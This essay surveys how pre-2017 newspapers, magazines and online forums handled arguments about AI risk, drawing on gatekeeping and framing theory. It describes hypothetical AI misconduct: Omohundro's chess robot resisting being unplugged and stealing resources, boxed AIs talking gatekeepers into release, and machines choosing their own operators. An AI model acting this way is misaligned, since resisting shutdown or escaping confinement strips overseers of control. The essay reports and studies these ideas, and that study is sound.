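# How newspapers and magazines handled AI risk arguments before 2017

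## The AI risk argument and the idea of media gatekeeping

AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Between about 2000 and 2016, a small number of researchers and writers developed the argument that this could happen, mainly on a few mailing lists and blogs. Most of the public never saw those discussions. They learned of the idea from newspapers and magazines, after editors and reporters had decided that it was news and how to present it. Media scholars call this process gatekeeping.

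### The argument in four steps

Proponents divided the argument up in various ways, but four steps cover most of what they wrote before 2017.

The AI risk argument starts from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, is possible. *Four Background Claims* (2015), which Nate Soares wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives the usual reason, which is that brains are physical systems and a computer can in principle reproduce what any physical system does. Soares added that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, so whatever sets people apart from chimpanzees is probably not very complicated. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for versions of the opposite view, that people have a collection of special-purpose abilities and there is no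 "generality" for engineers to build. Soares found that hard to reconcile with how readily people master subjects their ancestors never encountered.

The next claim is that such machines could exceed human ability. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Soares wrote that it would be surprising if humans were perfectly designed reasoners, just as it would be surprising if aeroplanes could not outfly birds. Physics seems to permit a simulated brain that runs thousands of times faster than a living one. MIRI was vague about dates, saying that human-level machines would probably arrive within a century, barring catastrophe.

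The third step, that the machine's goals need not match ours, rests on the orthogonality thesis. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its standard statement: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. A very intelligent machine might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about making paperclips. Bostrom argued that such a machine might not recognize what is right, even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because it could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

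This claim is about what is possible, not how likely a real machine is to have a bad goal. Bostrom did think, though, that a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than a humane one.

The last step is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who first set out the idea, called these tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, yet most of them have good reason to. He listed five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter,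 getting better technology and acquiring resources.

Omohundro's standard example was a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Roboticists tell nervous visitors that someone can always unplug such a machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the robot would have reason to prevent this, because it can't play chess once it is unplugged. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on and none if it is switched off. Any action that cuts the chance of being switched off from 5 per cent to 4 is then worth 100 games, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to the harm the action does. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has reason to resist anyone who wants it to play draughts as well, since that would mean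 less chess, and to acquire money and computing power, by theft if theft works. The argument doesn't require the robot to be malicious or conscious, and MIRI set consciousness aside as irrelevant to problem-solving.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object. Some told him that he was projecting human traits onto machines, and others that the reasoning applied only to creatures that had evolved. He answered that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria.

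The four steps do not establish that a machine with reason to resist its makers would succeed. MIRI treated this as a separate claim, that highly intelligent systems would come to shape the future. Soares called one part of that claim the most uncertain in his list, namely whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over everybody else, though he still expected that it could. Bostrom also noted that competition from other powerful agents, or a lack of cheap technology, could make seizing resources not worthwhile.

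Omohundro's practical conclusion was milder than his chess robot example might suggest. He asked for a proper science of how to give autonomous machines safe goals, rather than a ban on the machines. He had seen no evidence that giving them such goals was extremely hard.

### The organisations and the dates

Four organisations did much to promote the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He later came to think that AI might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that risk. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential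 Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area.

For most of the period, these were very small organizations with little standing among AI researchers. That changed quickly near the end of the period. In 2015, MIRI could cite a January conference with leading figures from universities and industry, the first competition for long-term AI safety grants, and the first sessions on safety and ethics at three of the field's main research conferences.

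| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | *Wired* magazine publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems |
| May 2006 | The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University |
| February 2008 | *The Basic AI Drives* appears in the proceedings of the first AGI conference |
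| February 2009 | Yudkowsky and others open the blog LessWrong |
| May 2012 | *The Superintelligent Will* appears in the journal *Minds and Machines* |
| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| December 2014 | The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
| January 2015 | FLI brings AI researchers and AI risk organisations together in Puerto Rico |
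| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go |

### Channels, gates and Mr. Gates

Gatekeeping theory grew out of the psychologist Kurt Lewin's research during the Second World War into why families eat what they do. His staff interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin reasoned that a family eats most of what reaches its table, so explaining its diet means explaining how the food gets there. Food moves step by step through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and at each gate along the way somebody lets it through or keeps it out. Understanding a family's diet therefore requires studying the gatekeeper, who in these households was nearly always the wife.

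Lewin noticed that the forces on either side of a gate can differ. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a cut of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price gives her a reason to make sure nobody wastes it. Similarly, a magazine that has already paid for months of reporting probably has a stronger reason to publish the story.

Shortly before his death Lewin extended the idea to the movement of news, and the journalism researcher David Manning White applied it to a newsroom. White published his study in 1950 and reprinted it with a new introduction in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964). He studied the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000, a man in his mid-forties whom he called Mr. Gates. Mr. Gates chose the national and international stories for the front page and its continuation pages from what three news agencies sent him, and he wrote the headlines.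 For one week in February 1949 he kept every dispatch he rejected. At one o'clock each morning, after the pages were finished, he wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

About 12,400 column inches of copy reached him that week, and he printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. Some of his reasons for rejecting stories were personal. He wrote "He's too Red" on one dispatch and "Propaganda" on sixteen. He disliked stories full of statistics and said he did not care for stories about suicide.

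White concluded that news selection is highly subjective, but his own count only partly supports this. In 423 notes, the editor dismissed an item as unworthy of print because it was dull, trivial, vague or otherwise no good. Another 910 notes gave reasons such as lack of space, waiting for later developments, distance from the paper's area, or a better version from another agency. A story that might have made the front page at half past seven had little chance at eleven. These reasons also involve judgement, since "no space" means that something else was given the space, but much of the selection depended on space and timing. White's 1964 introduction mentions a further difficulty. Walter Gieber studied sixteen Wisconsin wire editors in 1956 and found them passive, making no truly critical examination of what the wires sent. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses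 White's study alongside a 1955 study by Warren Breed of how news organisations train reporters to follow policy. On that view, the organisation controls what gets published as much as the individual editor does.

White's figures for science news are relevant to AI. Science made up under 2 per cent of the copy Mr. Gates received, but he used 63 of its 205 inches, a higher share than for any other category. The figures cover only one editor in one week, but they suggest that science stories may be scarce in print because few reach editors, rather than because editors turn them away.

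### What makes a story, and what a story makes of its subject

White had asked one editor for his reasons. The Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge tried to say in general which events become news. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), they compared the world to a radio dial crowded with stations, asked which signals a listener would stop for, and arrived at twelve factors. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue of the paper and the next, if it is big, if its meaning is clear and close to home, and if it fits what people already expect but still surprises them. A subject already in the news tends to stay there, and editors also look for a varied mix. The last four factors, which Galtung and Ruge tied to culture, favour powerful countries, powerful people, events that look like the work of particular individuals, and bad news.

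Galtung and Ruge derived their factors from what was known about perception, without observing journalists at work, and did not claim that the list was complete. As a set of expectations, it still suits AI risk well. Human extinction is bad news on the largest possible scale, but the risk was not an event with a date. Galtung and Ruge observed that the building of a dam goes unreported until somebody inaugurates it, and an argument about machines that might exist in fifty years has neither a construction project nor an inauguration to report. An editor therefore needed a news peg, such as a film, a book or a famous person's remark, as a reason to run the story now. A famous person's remark fits the factors especially well because it is brief and involves a powerful individual.

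How a newspaper frames a subject matters as well as whether it covers it. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that readers take it as one kind of problem and not another. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, listed four uses of a frame: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing moral judgement and recommending a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented a distant civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and support for the other side as the remedy.

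A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but 22 per cent did when the researchers described the same outcome as 400 deaths.

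Entman's four functions of framing distinguish versions of the AI risk story that look alike at first. In Omohundro's version, the danger comes from a badly chosen goal, nobody is wicked, and the remedy is research. If the danger instead comes from a machine that turns against its makers, the natural remedy is not to build it, or to dismiss the idea as a joke. Entman also doubted that balanced reporting corrects a frame, since a reporter can follow every rule of objectivity, scatter some opposing facts through the piece, and still leave the dominant picture intact. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it.

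### When readers could publish for themselves

Earlier gatekeeping theory assumed that the press controlled access to the public. By 2000 anyone with a modem could bypass the press, and the people who argued about AI risk did. *Gatekeeping, Gatewatching, Real-Time Feedback* (Bruns, 2014) describes how bloggers and communities of commentators challenged the old monopoly, often without doing any first-hand reporting. They monitor what news organisations publish, then cite, criticise and share it, which Bruns calls gatewatching in *Gatewatching and News Curation*. A detailed blog critique of a newspaper article about AI is an example.

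Heinderyckx and Vos (2016) argued in *Reformed gatekeeping* that gatekeeping still mattered because, although space online may be unlimited, money for reporting and readers' attention are not. They also described editors choosing stories less for their relevance and more for the clicks and shares they were likely to bring. Their main example was the lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. Local journalists covered the contamination and anyone could post about it on social media, but the story got little attention outside the state until national newspapers and television took it up. This is a single case, explained after the fact, but it illustrates the difference between being able to publish, which the forums could do from the start, and being able to reach the public.

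By this time scholars also used the word gatekeeping to cover how a story is shaped as well as whether it is selected. For an article on AI risk, this involves four decisions, which different people may make. An editor decides whether to run the story, which is the choice White studied. Somebody decides how to present it, and as with Mr. Gates, the person who writes the headline need not be the person who did the reporting. The reporter decides whom to quote, and so which authorities support or dispute the claim. Somebody also decides how much of the argument to print. Cuts can damage the AI risk argument unusually easily, because its conclusion sounds absurd without the steps that lead to it. A reader who is told about extinction but not about the chess robot example has to guess the machine's motive, and the most obvious guesses are human motives, like hatred or a wish to rule.

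## What the mailing lists and blogs argued, and who read them

People developed most of the AI risk argument in emails, blog posts and comments, mainly in five venues. The venues' memberships overlapped so much that some regulars of the 1990s were still arguing with each other twenty years later.

### From Extropians to Slate Star Codex

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991. Its subscribers hoped that technology would let people live indefinitely and overcome other human limits, so they came to AI as enthusiasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he wrote *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), wrote that the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas later appeared in the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

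The subscribers had earlier writing to draw on. Muehlhauser found most parts of the argument in print by 1993, some of them in novels. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 about machines that design better machines, and in 1970 he explained why a power switch is poor protection. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that locking such a machine up would fail too, because a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also set it free. The list gave people who had read this scattered material a place to argue about it.

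Few non-subscribers could read the discussions. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, and the site hosting the later archive blocked search engines, so those posts did not appear in Google results until a LessWrong reader copied the archive in 2012.

Yudkowsky started the SL4 list in 2000. The name stood for "shock level four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future. The list was narrower than Extropians, and much of it concerned what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose goals stay good for people however much it rewrites itself. The AI box experiments also came out of SL4, and they were a kind of test of Vinge's point. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and exchanged typed messages with a volunteer, the gatekeeper, who tried to keep it confined. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two games in 2002 and one in 2005, and in all three the gatekeeper let the AI out.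 Yudkowsky later said that he had also lost two. The players kept the conversations secret, so the games show only that one person can sometimes persuade another, but they became a standard reply to anyone who proposed confining an AI.

In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about the ways people fool themselves, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, evolution and AI became known as the Sequences, and they attracted readers who had no interest in living forever. Writing beside Hanson also gave him a capable opponent. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the Sequences to start LessWrong, a community site where any member could write. It became the main place to criticise the Singularity Institute. The Institute also looked for staff there, and in its account of that year it called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many of its visiting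 fellows had first heard of the Institute on LessWrong.

A psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013, covering medicine, politics and other subjects. He wrote readable essays about AI risk for people who had not read the Sequences. In May 2015 he published a list of prominent AI researchers who had expressed concern about AI risk, in reply to claims that no real AI researcher was worried.

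### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast a machine could improve itself

Whether a machine could outwit everybody depends partly on how quickly its abilities grow. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias, mainly in November and December 2008. Alexander, who was a newcomer at the time, put the audience in the thousands in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022). MIRI later collected the posts and a transcript of a live 2011 debate in a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the forum's word for an AI improving itself explosively fast.

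Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to make tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he offered was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a lead, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a big community of makers and users. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any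 better.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He argued that evolution produced the human brain, which invented technology but has never been able to redesign itself. Each discovery makes the next one easier, but the brain has stayed roughly the same since people invented farming. An AI that could rewrite its own code could change the part of itself that makes discoveries.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a bond to illustrate two kinds of growth. If the owner spends the interest, total returns grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the growth rate is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky reasoned that a machine with several such feedback loops would either fizzle out or grow explosively ("foom"). Growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right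 law of diminishing returns, which he considered unlikely.

One reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a rise lasting six months if, as he admitted, nobody could calculate the curve. He answered that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The reader still objected that people would do all the early work on the machine and that it would depend on the human economy for parts. Another reader pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a slow rise from a fast one. That objection is correct as it stands, because money at 2 per cent compound interest follows the same equation and takes 35 years to double.

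Yudkowsky's claim makes more sense with a more general equation, dy/dt = my^p. Each doubling takes longer than the last if p is below 1 and less time if p is above 1, in which case y reaches infinity in a finite time. Only p = 1 gives steady exponential growth, but growth can look fairly steady for a long while if p is close to 1 and m is small. Neither man had a measurement of p or m.

Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of the argument on what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a few deep principles of design. Like Soares, he pointed to how recently humans and chimpanzees diverged, and he added that the two have nearly the same brain areas, yet chimpanzees do no science. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a thinking machine. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge stock of facts, routines and skills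 that a mind holds. He compared minds to cities. Somebody could build a New York in the desert with better-placed roads and pipes, but few people would move there, because a city is good because of all the people already in it doing particular things.

Hanson thought it quite likely that machines would make the world economy grow much faster. But he doubted that one project in a basement could leave everybody else behind, since everybody else would have fast computers too. In the live debate, Yudkowsky came close to granting that these were separate questions. He distinguished whether a vast speed-up was possible from whether one group would get it first.

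Hanson and Yudkowsky were still far apart in their closing posts. Hanson described Yudkowsky's claim as twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect, and wrote that when people asked him to return to the core of the argument "there's just not much there". Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of slow progress before the critical point, and that his argument would hold just as well if the rise took two years. Hanson replied that if the machine became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it.

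Hanson's side seems stronger on the evidence they had. He could point to a record of how innovation spreads, while Yudkowsky relied on one biological case, that of humans, and an untested theory of his own. The human case does count as evidence, though, and Hanson conceded that something unusual had happened there. The disagreement matters because if AI advances slowly and has many owners, people have time to notice a machine's bad goals and correct them.

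### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Two years later the objection came from Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisers. The Institute had also helped pay for the start of his OpenCog project. When he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with hopes that he would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on his blog with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), and the argument continued on LessWrong.

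The Scary Idea, in his wording, was that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might kill everybody in the worst case. He objected to "highly likely", and complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for it. So he built one himself, out of four premises:

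1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift into having no respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Such a takeoff will probably end badly unless the machine was provably Friendly at the start.

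He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible. He doubted that values are fragile, since human values have changed constantly and survived. He thought an explosive takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on the last premise and wanted experiments.

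The reconstruction is mostly fair but has two weak points. First, it assumes that minds are chosen at random, and engineers don't choose them that way. Bostrom's point that a simple goal is easier to build in than a humane one is a better reason for the same worry. Second, the Institute worried less about nearly human values drifting than about programmers underestimating how hard it is to write those values down. Goertzel partly agreed. He called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and concluded that a machine would have to learn them by living among people, which offers no guarantees.

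He also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof the Institute wanted. A proof about a machine in the physical world would be only as reliable as current physics, nobody knew how to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal, and the one design of his own that came close needed more computing power than anyone could supply. He proposed instead to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics and thinking, and then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the rest. He feared that malicious people would get hold of the early machines. He added that people would also die if advanced AI were delayed, because it could cure diseases that kill people every day.

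Goertzel himself recognized that his plan made sense only if early machines stayed harmless while people studied them. It would be reckless if one of them might suddenly become far more capable. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated whether such a sudden jump was likely, and nobody had settled the question.

The post did affect LessWrong. In November 2010 a member posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asking the Institute for a formal paper addressing, among other things, the disagreement of the overwhelming majority of AI scientists. Muehlhauser later invited Goertzel to a long written exchange and began it with a list of things they agreed on. They published it as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012).

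### Karnofsky's case against the Institute

The most thorough criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Supporters of the Institute kept asking him to evaluate it. On GiveWell's blog, he had already regretted that many people laughed off discussion of AI, but he doubted that the Institute was a good place to give. GiveWell (2010) also recorded his plan to attend that year's Singularity Summit. He then debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's donors, in an exchange they made public (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). On 11 May 2012 he posted his verdict, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), only on LessWrong, because he believed that everyone interested would see it there.

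Karnofsky first objected that Friendly AI would not be safe even if the Institute succeeded in building it. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had a formal argument for its machine's goals, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, about cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. In Karnofsky's experience, complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

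The most discussed objection was about the difference between "tools" and "agents". A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent does the same kind of calculation, but its last instruction is to carry out the best action instead of showing it to the user. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software can run as a tool, that AGI probably could too, and that a tool has no motive to deceive anybody. He complained that the Institute simply assumed that AGI would be an agent. He made the same complaint about Omohundro, whose paper on drives defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. He was right to point this out, because the chess robot resists the off switch in order to win games, and the argument applies much less to a program that only prints recommended moves.

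Karnofsky's main remaining objection was that the scenario required many specific things to all be true. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

He was harder on the organisation. The Institute had few impressive endorsements, published little, and seemed to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality instead of improving its arguments. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors to keep their money for other work on catastrophic risks.

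Muehlhauser had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and let Karnofsky print his reaction above the post. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, or wrong but never clearly answered by the Institute in writing. Few newspapers print such an admission from the subject of a hostile article at the top of the piece. In the comments, he added that the organisation was making comprehensive changes.

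Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that asking an AI to "just show me the plan" sounds safe only in English. No program can examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so what it suggests depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. People could not check the answers either. If the machine offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user has to take it on trust. Telling the machine to choose plans that people will understand creates another problem. In an example a reader had supplied, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports, accurately, that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

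He also denied that tools are the natural form of software, since cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. To explain the Institute's silence on tool AI, he listed well-known people who had thought about safe AI, from Good and Marvin Minsky to Isaac Asimov, and said that none of them had thought of it as the obvious answer. He allowed that it might still turn out to be the best answer.

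Yudkowsky's technical argument was stronger, because a plan that nobody can check gives its user little protection. Karnofsky's complaint about the Institute still holds, since a group that had been warning about AI for years should have published this answer before a charity evaluator asked for it. Yudkowsky also did little to answer Karnofsky's point about feedback. Karnofsky and Goertzel wanted to learn from experiments, while Yudkowsky feared that the decisive experiment would leave no chance to run another. Whether that fear is justified again depends on how fast the machine improves.

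Karnofsky later changed his mind about the subject's priority. In May 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, would make AI risk a major priority for the year, and in August it gave MIRI $500,000. Much else had happened by then, so the LessWrong exchange can explain only part of the change.

### The forums' own gates

Writers on these sites did not face Mr. Gates's shortage of space, but the sites still filtered what people read. SL4's moderators could end a thread, and in 2010 Yudkowsky deleted the LessWrong post containing the thought experiment later known as Roko's basilisk. LessWrong's members did most of the filtering by voting on posts and comments, and the software hid comments whose score fell too low. Karnofsky's critique became one of the highest-scoring posts on the site, although such a system can easily punish dissent.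 One member called the critique excellent and proposed, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, giving each objection its own thread so that none would get lost. But Karnofsky was well known, polite and extremely thorough, and a newcomer with a cruder version of the same doubts could expect less patience.

The vocabulary kept out more people than the moderators did. In the 2008 debate, even Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, misused the word "friendliness". He applied it to the danger that one competitor might dominate the rest, while Yudkowsky used it for a machine's ultimate values. Yudkowsky told him that this suggested very little familiarity with his positions, and later supposed that Hanson had not read all the way through the relevant posts. If Hanson had not read them, an AI professor or a reporter on deadline was unlikely to. One reader of *Hard Takeoff*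 asked whether FOOM was an acronym. In 2016 Yudkowsky invited the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first step, the orthogonality thesis, too full of jargon to judge, although the thesis can be stated in one plain sentence.

The readership was narrow too. LessWrong's own surveys drew more than a thousand responses a year from 2011, overwhelmingly from men, with an average age in the late twenties and computing as the most common line of work. Respondents were volunteers, so the figures describe keen members better than casual visitors. A few readers had disproportionate influence. Tallinn had money and connections, and he could quote Moshe Looks, who led AGI work at Google, telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".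 The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read through the 730-page ebook of the 2008 debate and described it on his blog for readers who might not finish it (Häggström, 2013).

That length gave the forums a great advantage over the press. Hanson and Yudkowsky could spend weeks finding out where they disagreed, which no magazine would have paid for. Knowledgeable readers also tended to correct errors. When Muehlhauser wrote that posts to the Extropians list from before 1998 were private, a reader pointed out that the archive he had uploaded went back to 1996, and Muehlhauser answered that he had probably got the year wrong. Another reader objected that his history left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, where his timeline ended, and the reader replied that nobody criticises an idea until somebody starts promoting it.

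Because it was made on mailing lists and blogs, the argument went for years without the checks that academics trust. Commenters can catch a wrong date in hours, but they can't require a hostile specialist to read the whole case and report on it, as a journal editor can. An idea could seem settled because regulars had discussed it many times, even though no one else had. Academics who looked found the central claims spread over hundreds of informal posts, mixed with fiction and advice on clear thinking, and often without references to the existing literature. Even Goertzel, an adviser to the Institute, had needed to assemble the argument himself, and many academics could reasonably decide that doing so wasn't their job.

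### Wait But Why

Tim Urban, a blogger from outside the forums, eventually assembled the forums' arguments for a general audience. Between 22 and 27 January 2015, he published two posts on superintelligence on Wait But Why, his blog of very long explanations illustrated with stick figures. He had no editor to convince and needed no news peg, although the subject was in the news that winter.

Urban drew heavily on Bostrom's book and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superintelligence to go well. He included the steps of the argument that short articles usually cut. To explain the machine's motive, he invented Turry, a robot arm that a small company builds to write friendly notes by hand. Its instructions are to write as many notes as it can and keep getting better at it. The engineers briefly connect Turry to the internet. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is still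 writing notes. The story is a version of the paperclip machine told without technical terms.

Muehlhauser thought Urban's two posts were probably among the most widely read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's bestseller a decade earlier. He agreed with most of what Urban wrote but thought many details needed correcting or clarifying, so he replied passage by passage. On LessWrong, his reply would have appeared directly under the original, but he published it on his personal website, which had a small fraction of Urban's readers.

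## Which AI risk stories editors accepted, and how many they ran

Tim Urban could publish two very long posts on superintelligence without an editor's approval, but a writer who wanted to cover the subject in a newspaper or magazine had to interest an editor first. Few writers managed this at the large American publications between 2000 and 2013. Five well-known articles give a fair idea of what it took to interest an editor.

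### Five articles and their pegs

*Wired* published Bill Joy's roughly 11,000-word essay in April 2000. It was newsworthy because a co-founder of Sun Microsystems was unexpectedly warning against new technology, even though no event had prompted it. Galtung and Ruge had listed both surprise and powerful people among the things that make news. Joy also had a good story to tell. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It included a passage about people gradually handing their decisions over to machines. Joy agreed with much of the passage, then turned the page and learned that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs.

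Joy worried about intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, still wanted to speed AI up at the time, so *Wired* gave its readers a gloomier account of AI than the institute's own.

In July 2009 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story by John Markoff, a technology reporter, about a meeting of researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, had held the meeting that February at Asilomar, on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss limits on genetic engineering, which gave Markoff's story a historical parallel.

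The researchers were less worried about losing control of AI than a front-page story on the subject might suggest. Markoff reported that they mostly discounted the idea of a single superintelligence and were more concerned about weapons that kill without human orders, criminals getting hold of AI, and jobs. The panel's interim report that August recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The most prominent newspaper story about loss of control in these years therefore came from a group that mostly did not expect it to happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky had finished a much more relevant debate two months before the Asilomar meeting, but a disagreement between two bloggers did not give newspapers an event to report. A film release did, and in May 2009 Markoff had used *Terminator Salvation*, which was then opening in cinemas, to introduce an article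 about superintelligent machines.

*Time* put Kurzweil's ideas on its cover in February 2011, with the promise that people would become immortal in 2045. Lev Grossman's article opens in 1965, when Kurzweil, aged 17, went on a television game show and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. The reason for running the story was again mostly Kurzweil himself, although the issue was on sale the week IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Kurzweil had real inventions to his name and gave an exact year, whereas MIRI stayed vague about dates.

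Grossman gave the danger one short passage, in which he mentioned that the Singularity Institute wanted AI to be friendly and remarked that bringing a superior life-form into one's own habitat is a basic Darwinian mistake. He did not explain how a machine with a harmless goal could become dangerous. He also described the Institute's Singularity Summit of August 2010, so the organisation most worried about AI appeared in *Time* mainly as host to people who were looking forward to the technology. The *Times* had also focused on enthusiasts in June 2010, in a long feature on Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, and its wealthy supporters.

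In January 2013, *The New York Times* ran an essay by Huw Price in The Stone, its online philosophy series. The news peg was CSER, a new institute that Price, Rees and Tallinn had recently announced and that had already made headlines. Price began with a taxi ride he had shared in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease.

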